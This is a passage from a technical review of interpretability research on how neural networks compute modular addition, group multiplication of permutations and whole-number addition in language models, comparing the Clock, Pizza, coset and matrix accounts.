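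The evidence that networks prefer exact cosets is mixed. With p = 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, and networks without attention used noticeably fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33 than for others. With p = 91 and the prime p = 89, all frequencies were about equally common. McCracken and colleagues count both results in their favour. They take the first to suggest that networks use cosets where they can, and the second to suggest that networks do the same thing whether or not exact cosets exist. Because their theory fits either outcome, each result gives it only limited support.

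### Fits across depths and designs

The main test of the simple-neuron model is a replacement experiment. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers, with no attention, uniform attention or learned attention, over a wide grid of learning rates and weight penalties, using ten random starts for each combination. They then replaced every first-layer neuron with its best-fitting simple neuron, and every later neuron with a sum of waves at the frequencies found in the first layer. Over a large part of the grid, all ten networks at each setting kept 100% accuracy.

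Networks without attention needed only waves in a and waves in b, however deep they were. Transformers also needed waves in a + b, but only after the first layer. The first-layer result bears most directly on Clock, because attention that multiplied a by b would deliver waves in a + b to that layer. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons of their one-layer transformer in terms of waves in a + b. The replacements are better evidence than a close fit alone, because the network had to keep working with them. But they test only accuracy, so they could miss a part of each neuron that widens the margin between answers without changing which one scores highest.

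Many neurons in narrow networks carry a weaker wave of a second frequency, which fades as the layer widens from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In one set of runs, about a quarter contained neurons that combined several multiples of one frequency. When McCracken and colleagues deleted a whole group of these neurons in one example, accuracy hardly fell.

Another research group has found the same first-layer pattern. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a two-layer transformer trained with p = 59 on problems such as "b = 17, what is b + 19?", which require looking up a variable before adding. The second attention layer fetched the two numbers and passed on something very close to the sum of their vectors, and the neurons' inputs closely matched a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. When this part of the network was isolated and run on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94%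 of the sums right. Attention was fully learned, so the network could have multiplied at that stage. However, the paper analysed only one training run, and attention in this task also had to look up the variable.

The replacement experiments also help resolve an older disagreement about how many frequencies networks use. Theoretical work had concluded that they use all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had found only a handful. McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on moduli from 59 to 66 and found that each result was correct for its own network design. With one hidden layer and no trained embedding, a network learns about p/2 frequencies. Adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful. The group doesn't know why. Although they argue for a single algorithm, they concede that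 the two kinds of network may be learning something significantly different that everyone has missed.

### A disc or a torus

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group turns from single neurons to clusters, each made up of all the first-layer neurons of one frequency. What a cluster can represent depends on the phases of its neurons, that is, on how far each wave is shifted. Suppose the two waves in each neuron have the same phase φ. The neuron's input is then

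cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos(φ)·(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin(φ)·(sin(wa) + sin(wb)).

The phase differs from neuron to neuron, but the two sums in brackets are the same for the whole cluster. A cluster of any size therefore carries only two numbers about each pair. These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc when plotted for all pairs.

If the two phases are unrelated, the cluster carries four numbers instead: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another. The set of all such pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus into the disc, so the disc is a projection of the torus.

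In a pure Clock, first-layer neurons would respond to a + b alone, and the pairs would lie on a circle, which is neither of these shapes. The theorem rules this out for clusters of simple neurons if both phases follow the same random distribution. It therefore rules out Clock in practice only if trained networks meet those conditions.

The group tested this on four designs, all with p = 59. Two had no attention, one adding the embeddings and the other placing them side by side. The other two were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with learned attention. In Model A and Model B, the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, a single cluster's inputs filled a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two directions. Both clusters responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature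 of Pizza. In a network with side-by-side embeddings, the inputs formed a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four directions.

To see whether these cases were typical, the group trained 703 one-layer networks. (The main text gives 703 as the total, while the appendix gives it as the number for each design.) For each neuron, they recorded which input pair (a, b) activated it most. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. Neurons in three of the designs clustered along that line, and only those in the side-by-side networks were widely spread.

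They compared these patterns using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. In the appendix, uniform and learned attention differed by 0.034 (the main figure gives 0.024), while each differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.20. The difference between uniform and learned attention was small but still statistically significant.

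The group then counted holes to track the shapes through deeper networks, training networks of one, two and three layers from 100 random starts each. A disc has no holes, a circle encloses one, and a torus has two independent loops and a hollow interior. Persistent homology, a standard technique, estimates these features from a set of points, here the 3,481 input pairs. In the first layer, the networks that added embeddings and both kinds of transformer mostly gave discs, whereas the side-by-side networks gave tori. From the second layer on, the first three designs gave either a disc or a circle, and the side-by-side networks gave a circle. Transformers with learned attention had slightly fewer discs in the later layers than those with uniform attention.

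Every network's logits should form a ring, since the right answers form a circle. The method counted some as discs, but in every case the group checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. Counting holes is also crude because any shape without holes counts as a disc. It is informative about the first layer mainly because a pure Clock would have shown up there as a circle.

The paper presents all four designs as different ways of computing the same map, from a pair of circle positions to the position of their sum. That description is broad, since any correct network has to compute the sum from the pair somehow. The finding about Model B's first layer is narrower and is stronger evidence against the two-algorithm account.

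Even so, the disc doesn't eliminate multiplication entirely. The group reports in an appendix that some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention also carry a wave in a + b, and it describes attention as a weak extra source of multiplication. This is consistent with the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where attention multiplied for two of the five frequencies. The small share of variance outside the disc may also matter more than its size suggests, because variance measures how much a signal varies, not how much the output depends on it.

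### What the older metrics measured

Zhong and colleagues used two metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, and found a clear gap between the two kinds of network, which the case for a single algorithm has to explain. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues in appendix E that both metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. Networks that add the embeddings must have equal phases, and they have high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance. Side-by-side networks, which are free to have unequal phases, have the opposite scores. Transformers with uniform attention have difficulty learning unequal phases, so they stay closer to the adding networks. Transformers with learned attention have more freedom, and their scores range widely between the extremes, depending on how well a network's frequencies complement one another and how far its neurons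 have moved from equal phases.

Results from Sager and colleagues fit this explanation. In their side-by-side networks, trained with p = 31, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, higher than in Model B. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. So a network with no attention mechanism to multiply a by b can look more like a Clock than Model B does.

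The group's claim in the appendix that the metrics show only a small gap between uniform and learned attention is less convincing. The group recomputed gradient symmetricity on every combination of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. In the group's own table, the discrepancy between the two kinds of attention is 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, labeled a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The scores overlap, and neither metric identifies the design every time. But gradient symmetricity separates the two designs fairly well, so learned attention does change how the network uses its inputs. The dispute is about whether that change amounts to a new algorithm or a shift in phases.

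Zhong and colleagues found that Model B's accuracy still didn't depend on a − b when only one circle was left, and this remains unexplained. A network whose neurons used only the disc should be less accurate on nearly opposite pairs, as Model A was. The few neurons with a wave in a + b might explain Model B's result, or a weaker wave at twice the main frequency might, like the one Yip and colleagues found. Neither of the group's papers repeats the single-circle test.

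### Why training produces waves

If networks of many designs end up with the same kind of neuron, something in the task or the training must favour it. Part of the answer is that waves make it possible to multiply using only a sum. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a complete set of weights for a network whose neurons square their input. Each neuron receives a wave in a with phase φ₁ and a wave in b with phase φ₂, and squaring their sum gives

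1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The useful term is the fourth, a wave in a + b. The output weights form a wave in c with phase φ₃, and multiplying by it produces a term cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃), along with several others. If every neuron satisfies φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, the phases in this term cancel, so it peaks at the right answer in every neuron and the contributions add up. The other terms keep phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel out when there are enough neurons.

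This also helps explain how neurons that receive only a sum can perform computation that Nanda and colleagues partly attributed to attention. ReLU doesn't square its input, but Gromov's weights also work with it if the layer is wider. Gromov trained such networks with plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and this produced very similar weights, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ strongly concentrated around zero.

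*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training favors waves over other solutions. It describes other weights that get every sum right without any dominant frequencies, and shows that their margins are smaller. Weight decay favors weights that give the largest margin for their size. Morwani and colleagues work out which weights do this for a one-layer network with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons (232 for p = 59). They treat all input pairs as equally important, find the individual neurons that add most to the average margin, and combine them so that no pair has a smaller margin than any other.

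In every maximum-margin network, each neuron has just one frequency, and at least one neuron has each frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) gives the full theorem, in which each neuron's three sets of weights are cosine waves whose phases satisfy Gromov's condition. So a general preference for large margins is enough to produce simple neurons.

The theorem assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the size of the weights is measured by adding the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. Morwani and colleagues did find similar waves in a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary weight penalty. The theorem also doesn't explain why networks with trained embeddings use only a few frequencies, because the best possible network it describes uses all of them.

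The theorem doesn't describe how training gets there, either. He et al. describe that process as a lottery within each neuron. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its initial size and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. (Their network adds the embeddings, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and Gromov's condition becomes a doubling.) The frequency with the best initial combination of size and phase grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron.

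Across the network, the phases within each frequency end up spread almost evenly around the circle, which lets the unwanted terms cancel. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy neurons. Their proofs mostly concern squaring neurons, but their experiments used ReLU. The lottery would explain why the frequencies vary between runs while the form of the neurons stays the same, a case of weak rather than strong universality.

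*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) reports networks whose input weights formed near-square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of cosines. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons, p = 97, side-by-side inputs and no trained embedding. Among neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase still equalled the sum of the input phases almost exactly. A cosine explains only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in a perfect square wave, so the simple-neuron formula describes these neurons only roughly. An approximate coset describes them better, since a near-square wave gives nearly the same value to every number in one half of the circle.

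Square waves may work slightly better with ReLU. When Swaroop built networks of 256 neurons from ideal waves, accuracy was 98.5% with square input waves and 97.9% with cosines. With neurons that square their input, cosines were better at every width until both reached 100%.

Swaroop also found the same structure in networks that had failed to learn the rule. One set of networks, trained with 30% of the labels wrong, got only 0.4% of the held-out sums right. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced all the weights with ideal waves that had those values, which raised average accuracy to 95.8%. A check on random weights indicated that the procedure alone didn't create this result. The pattern therefore forms even when noise hides it, as one would expect if the task strongly favours waves.

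### Networks the unified account may not cover

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had no clean circles in their embeddings, and McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem too. They trained a network with p = 91 and compared its principal components in pairs. When both components of a pair had the same frequency, the tokens formed a circle. When one had frequency 35 and the other had frequency 8, the tokens traced a looping curve. On this view, a non-circular plot comes from mistakenly pairing components of two different circles.

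This explanation works for the looping curves, but it covers less than the group claims. Zhong and colleagues' filter checked whether each of the four largest components followed a single wave, not whether the plots showed circles, so a network like the example could pass. The networks that failed had components that weren't clean waves, and the example doesn't explain why. Blended frequencies could be the cause in some of them, but the group shows no analysis of this for the networks whose tokens lie along a line.

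The replacement experiments are a better argument for a single algorithm, because McCracken and colleagues didn't select networks for circular embeddings. If first-layer neurons are simple across most settings, how the embeddings look matters less. But McCracken and colleagues used much smaller weight penalties than Zhong and colleagues did, so their sample may not include the networks that were hardest to explain.

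Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Their 2023 paper already allowed for several imperfect Pizzas running in parallel and for "more complex solutions", so some of the new findings are compatible with it. The disc in Model B is harder to reconcile with the paper, because Model B was their example of a Clock. However, they also reported sharp transitions between Clock and Pizza as attention rate and width changed, which suggests that the two algorithms are distinct. A gradual loosening of the phases might also produce such a boundary, but the unifying papers train transformers only at attention rates of 0 and 1, so they don't cover the range where the transition occurs.

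## Networks trained on other groups

A similar disagreement arose when researchers extended the task from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. The operation is associative, one member is an identity that leaves every member unchanged, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. This group is cyclic, meaning that repeatedly adding 1 reaches every member and returns to the start. The task has the same form for other groups. The network receives two members, a and b, and must output ab, the result of combining them.

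Permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects, are the main case. Three teams examined small networks trained to combine permutations and gave three different accounts of how the networks do it. These networks all had the same design and task, so the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret a network. Model A and Model B, by contrast, had different kinds of attention, which could explain why they behaved differently.

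### Permutations of three objects

Three objects have six permutations. Each can be written as the list of places to which objects 1, 2 and 3 move, so 213 swaps the first two objects and leaves the third in place. If a = 213 and b = 132, and ab means applying b first and then a, then ab = 231. For example, b sends object 3 to place 2, and a sends whatever is in place 2 to place 1, so ab sends object 3 to place 1. The opposite order gives ba = 312, so order matters, unlike in addition.

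Matrices can represent permutations. Column i of the matrix has a single 1, in the row for the place where object i goes. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab (slashes separate the rows):

(0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1) · (1 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 0) = (0 0 1 / 1 0 0 / 0 1 0)

Any assignment of matrices with this property is a representation of the group. It is irreducible if the matrices can't be split into smaller independent blocks. The 3 × 3 matrices can be split, because every permutation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a plane in which the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the six permutations are its three rotations and three reflections. These 2 × 2 matrices form the standard representation, which is irreducible. For five objects, the standard representation has four dimensions. Another representation, the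 sign representation, is one-dimensional and equals 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a 3 × 3 permutation matrix, this is the number of objects that stay in place, which is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for the two permutations that move everything. Removing the fixed direction gives the standard representation and lowers each trace by 1, to 2, 0 and −1.

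### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group members by multiplying such matrices. Most of their networks had a separate embedding for each input, one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the procedure is:

1. The embeddings convert a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
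3. The output weights score each possible answer c by a trace:

   logit(c) = tr( ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹) ) = tr( ρ(abc⁻¹) )

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c is the right answer. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa. Multiplying rotations adds their angles, so the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). This is twice the Clock logit, which makes Clock a special case of this procedure.

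The main example was a network with 128 neurons that learned the 120 permutations of five objects. The traces of the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with these two patterns lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings had room for 120 independent patterns but used 17, which correspond to the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrices and the single entry of the sign. Seven neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation, and two never switched on.

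In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance, while those of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained most of the rest. Yet deleting the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than uniform guessing, while deleting the other parts did not raise it. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices for ab almost exactly from the neurons' activations.

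This recovery is weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than it looks. The logits are weighted sums of the activations. If the logits follow the trace formula, the entries of ρ(ab) can be computed from them, and therefore from the activations, whatever steps the network used. The multiplication is easy to follow only for the sign. When x and y are each 1 or −1, their product xy equals 1 − |x − y|, and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value.

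To test universality, the team trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. They trained both this design and a transformer on each group, using four random starts for each combination of group and design. For every group, a few irreducible representations explained, on average, at least 93% of the variance in the networks' embeddings and output weights.

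The representations a network used varied from run to run. In 50 runs on permutations of five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and standard representations. Some learned more, but none learned the six-dimensional representation. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the networks without attention. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in its weak form but not in its strong form.

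The trace formula fitted permutations better than modular addition. In the networks without attention, keeping only the ρ(ab) part of the activations lowered the average loss for all five non-cyclic groups but raised it for both cyclic ones. For modulus 113, the loss rose from 0.000016 to 0.0069. The formula therefore leaves out something the networks use for modular addition, perhaps minor frequencies or terms that depend on a − b.

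### Counting shared cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign representation. They argue that the networks instead use subgroups, smaller groups inside the full one. The permutations that leave a chosen object in place form a subgroup called that object's point stabiliser. The cosets of this subgroup sort the permutations by where they send that object, or by which object they send to a given place.

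A neuron can detect whether ab belongs to one of these cosets without multiplying anything. Take three objects and the coset of permutations that send object 3 to place 1. Give the places 1, 2 and 3 the values v = 1, 0 and −1. If b sends object 3 to place i, and a sends place j to place 1, the neuron receives

v(j) − v(i).

This is zero exactly when i = j, which is when ab sends object 3 to place 1. For a = 213 and b = 132, both i and j are 2, so the neuron stays off. When i and j differ, the input is positive or negative. ReLU removes the negative values, but a second neuron with the signs reversed responds to them. When either neuron is on, its output weights favour the answers outside the coset.

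Nine such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify ab by elimination. The more cosets a candidate c shares with ab, the higher its score.

Stander and colleagues checked this in 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) to find the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's inputs. They then divided the summed variance within the cosets by the total variance. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons and below one in a million for most of those.

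They then deleted the neurons that fitted the coset pattern worst. Removing those with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, but there were few such neurons to remove. A stricter cut-off is more informative because it removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy stayed at 100%.

The team also altered the five-object networks in ways that should break a coset circuit or leave it intact. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the two inputs from cancelling, for example, while reversing both should do no harm. The results matched the predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the experiments on addition modulo 53 and got the same pattern:

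| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

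Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups other than the identity and the whole group, so the network can't be using exact cosets. (McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their approximate cosets extend to all groups, which would include this one.) The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss for modulus 53 as well, so that result is also weak support, although Stander and colleagues considered it especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication.

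Other evidence concerns cosets more directly. The output weights of neurons that respond to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, such as the stabilisers of two different objects. The circuits for one subgroup of ten permutations were also in different irreducible representations in different runs, although they behaved identically. The matrix account would class these as different circuits.

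### Why the outputs could not settle it

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that the logits follow a trace, and the three-object case shows why this doesn't count against cosets. For a = 213 and b = 132, the right answer is 231. Two permutations share a point-stabiliser coset for each object that they send to the same place:

| Possible answer c | Cosets shared with 231 | Trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation |
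|---|---|---|
| 231 | 3 | 2 |
| 213 | 1 | 0 |
| 132 | 1 | 0 |
| 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | 0 | −1 |

The number of shared cosets is always one more than the trace of c⁻¹ab in the standard representation. Each shared coset corresponds to an object that ab and c send to the same place, which means c⁻¹ab leaves that object fixed. With three objects, the number of fixed objects is the trace of a 3 × 3 permutation matrix, and the trace in the standard representation is 1 less. With five objects, the possible counts are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the corresponding traces are 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1.

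Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the ranking of the answers, the margin or the loss. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts cosets would therefore give equivalent outputs on every input, and researchers could distinguish them only by their internal steps. Stander and colleagues proved more generally that coset counts also correlate with traces for other suitable subgroups, so they expected the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues had found.

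The embeddings are ambiguous too. Any function that is constant on the cosets of a point stabiliser is a linear combination of a constant and the entries of the matrices of the standard representation. Finding those entries in the embeddings could therefore mean that the network stores matrices, or that it sorts permutations by where they send a particular object.

### A circuit that both accounts had missed

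Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects. In every network, each neuron used a single irreducible representation, and its inputs were nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues argued that neither property explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The matrix account didn't explain how ReLU neurons perform multiplication. The coset account specified where a neuron's input should be zero but not its other values. If those values were chosen poorly, the input could be close to zero for many other pairs, and the network would perform badly.

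The missing structure involves a small set of vectors that the group's matrices merely shuffle among themselves. For three objects these can be the corners of the triangle, and for five they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, r and s. Its weights also depend on a direction q, which is the same for all the neurons in a circuit. Up to scale, they are

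- r·ρ(a)q for the first input,
- −q·ρ(b)s for the second input,
- −r·ρ(c)s for each possible answer c.

In the three-object example, q gives the corners the values 1, 0 and −1, and the pair made of corners 1 and 3 gives exactly the coset neuron described above. The addition is that all nine neurons use the same three values. When they do, the sum over all pairs of corners simplifies to

logit(c) = −Σ r·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)s · ReLU(q·r − q·s).

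The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is the correct answer. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant. Changing an input only changes which answer gets which score, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs. For modular addition, the combination is c − a − b. The Clock formula is bi-equivariant because it depends only on this combination, but the Pizza formula isn't because it has an extra factor that depends on a − b.

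The terms with r = s drop out of the sum because the ReLU is zero there. In those terms, r·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)s would be largest for the right answer, so omitting them helps the right answer because of the minus sign. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues prove that no wrong answer can score higher than the right one for any direction q.

In the example with a = 213 and b = 132, the formula gives 0 for the right answer, −1 for 213 and 132, and −2 for 321, 123 and 312, ignoring a constant. The trace and the coset count both give 321 the same score as 213 and 132. The circuit therefore gives the same answer the highest score but doesn't quite compute either of these simpler measures. This kind of difference could account for some of the 15% of variance that the traces left unexplained in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied.

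Each earlier team had thus found a real property of the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that an input weight function has the form r·ρ(a)q, with r from such a set, exactly when it belongs to one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. For example, the trace of the standard representation belongs to one irreducible representation, but it can't be constant on cosets because it reaches its maximum only at the identity.

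The circuit also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members for the standard representation and ten for the product. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of these vectors, so the standard representation takes 25 neurons and the product takes 100, most of a 128-neuron layer. Ranking all the representations from smallest set to largest also ranks them from most to least often learned.

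### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a partly correct explanation would fail, so they used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a bound, which must hold even if the explanation is false. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy and require less computation than running the network on every input.

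At one extreme, a verifier that always returns 0% is valid and requires no computation, but it is useless. At the other, running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. This would be impossible for a realistic network, which has too many possible inputs.

For the new circuit, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. All pairs have the same margin in that network, so checking one pair is enough. The verifier then calculates how far the real logits could be from the ideal ones for each pair. Where this distance is smaller than the ideal margin, the real network must also be right, and the share of such pairs is the guaranteed accuracy. Brute force takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the cube of the group's size, and this method reduces the cube to a square.

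On the 100 networks, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for about half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. Many of the failures occurred because either the direction q varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The networks where q varied also had higher losses and larger weights. Excluding both kinds of network raised the average guarantee to 91.7% for the remaining 55.

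A verifier built from the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. This doesn't refute the account, because the verifier must use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a clumsy proof. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, and by this standard the new circuit is well supported for about half of the networks. How the other half work is still partly unknown, even though they get essentially every answer right.

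### What training provably produces

These findings all came from inspecting trained networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed the training process in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron in such a network settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different, with probability one over the random starting weights.

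For modular addition, the theorem gives the same single-frequency neurons and phase condition as the earlier work. For larger matrices, it also shows that the weights become rank one, so two vectors determine the whole coefficient matrix. A neuron in the standard representation of the permutations of five objects could use 16 independent coefficients for each input, but it ends up with the form r·ρ(a)q for a and q·ρ(b)s for b, with the same q in both. Wu and colleagues had measured this form in trained networks.

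The proof assumes that the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, and that the weight vectors keep a fixed length. It also assumes that training uses every pair, so the theorem does not cover held-out pairs or grokking. An approximation that is accurate only while the logits are small replaces the true loss. He and colleagues show that the approximate training path stays close to the true one for a limited time, but the theorem describes where the approximate path ends.

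Settling on one representation doesn't guarantee right answers either. In a second stage of training, He and colleagues freeze the patterns and let only their scale grow, which drives the loss towards zero if the right answer already has the highest logit. They prove that the right answer does have the highest logit for a class of commutative groups that includes addition modulo an odd number, if the network is very wide and uses the same embedding for both inputs. Apart from a constant, such a network with inputs a and b gives a score of 2 to the right answer, 1 to each of a + a and b + b, and 0 to every other answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2, while 6 (3 + 3) and 3 (5 + 5) score 1 each. For groups where order matters, the evidence is experimental. A network trained on one such group, with 21 members, reached perfect accuracy.

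The results also differ from earlier ones on which representations are common. In a wide network trained on permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because these have a larger share of the random starting weights. In the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues on permutations of five objects, the one-dimensional sign representation was among the most common and the six-dimensional representation never appeared. Which representations are common evidently depends on the training set-up as well as on the group.

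The theorem treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't establish whether a network uses matrices or cosets. The circuit Wu and colleagues describe also requires all its neurons to share one q and to draw r and s from a small set, and the theorem proves neither condition. Using squaring neurons may also matter. Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the term 2·(r·ρ(a)q)·(q·ρ(b)s). If q points evenly in all directions across many neurons, averaging this term over q gives a multiple of r·ρ(ab)s, which is a component of the product matrix. Such a squaring network would multiply matrices much as Chughtai and colleagues proposed, while a ReLU network with a single q would reach the same answers by elimination. He and colleagues leave open how these directions are distributed for groups such as permutations.

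## How large language models add whole numbers

Research on large language models has produced a third view, that a network may add numbers by running several partial methods side by side instead of a single algorithm. Each method would narrow down the answer, and the network would combine their scores. Zhong and colleagues suspected something similar in small networks that seemed to mix Clock and Pizza circles. A language model can mix methods that have much less in common, such as a rough estimate of the sum's size and a memorised table of digits.

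Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so the size of the inputs helps predict the answer. The last digit does wrap, because it is the sum of the inputs' last digits modulo 10. Models receive numbers as text, and many have a single token for every whole number up to some limit (361 in GPT-J, 999 in Llama 3), so 36 is one symbol with no visible digits, much like a token in the small networks. Addition is also a tiny part of what these models learn. They train by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text, and researchers can't easily tell which sums that text contained. The models also sometimes get sums wrong.

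A language model has dozens of layers. Each token has a vector, and every attention layer and every layer of neurons adds something to it. The answer comes from the vector at the last token, which is often the equals sign.

### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave an early account of how a large language model adds. They took GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in words. The trained model answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly. To see what each layer contributed, they used the model's output weights to convert that layer's output into scores for possible answers.

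Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that left the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For 15 + 93, the neurons in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and those in layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

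Since ordinary numbers have no modulus, these studies describe a wave by its period, the distance after which it repeats. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. The strongest short waves in GPT-2-XL had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the short waves (periods up to about 10) or the longer ones, and measured accuracy again:

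| Waves removed | From attention only | From neurons only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fitted the two roles. Without the longer waves in the neurons, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

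The short waves came from the earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on sums alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy without clear short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the text-trained model and frozen. The small networks in earlier sections learned waves from sums alone, but they were doing modular addition, which has no size to estimate. In ordinary addition, a network could get most sums right without clear short waves.

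Zhou and colleagues also looked at mistakes by models they hadn't trained further. All of GPT-4's wrong sums were off by a multiple of 10, as were 93% of GPT-J's. They took this as a sign of the same mechanism, but it's weak evidence, because a person who forgets to carry also ends up off by 10.

### Numbers on a helix

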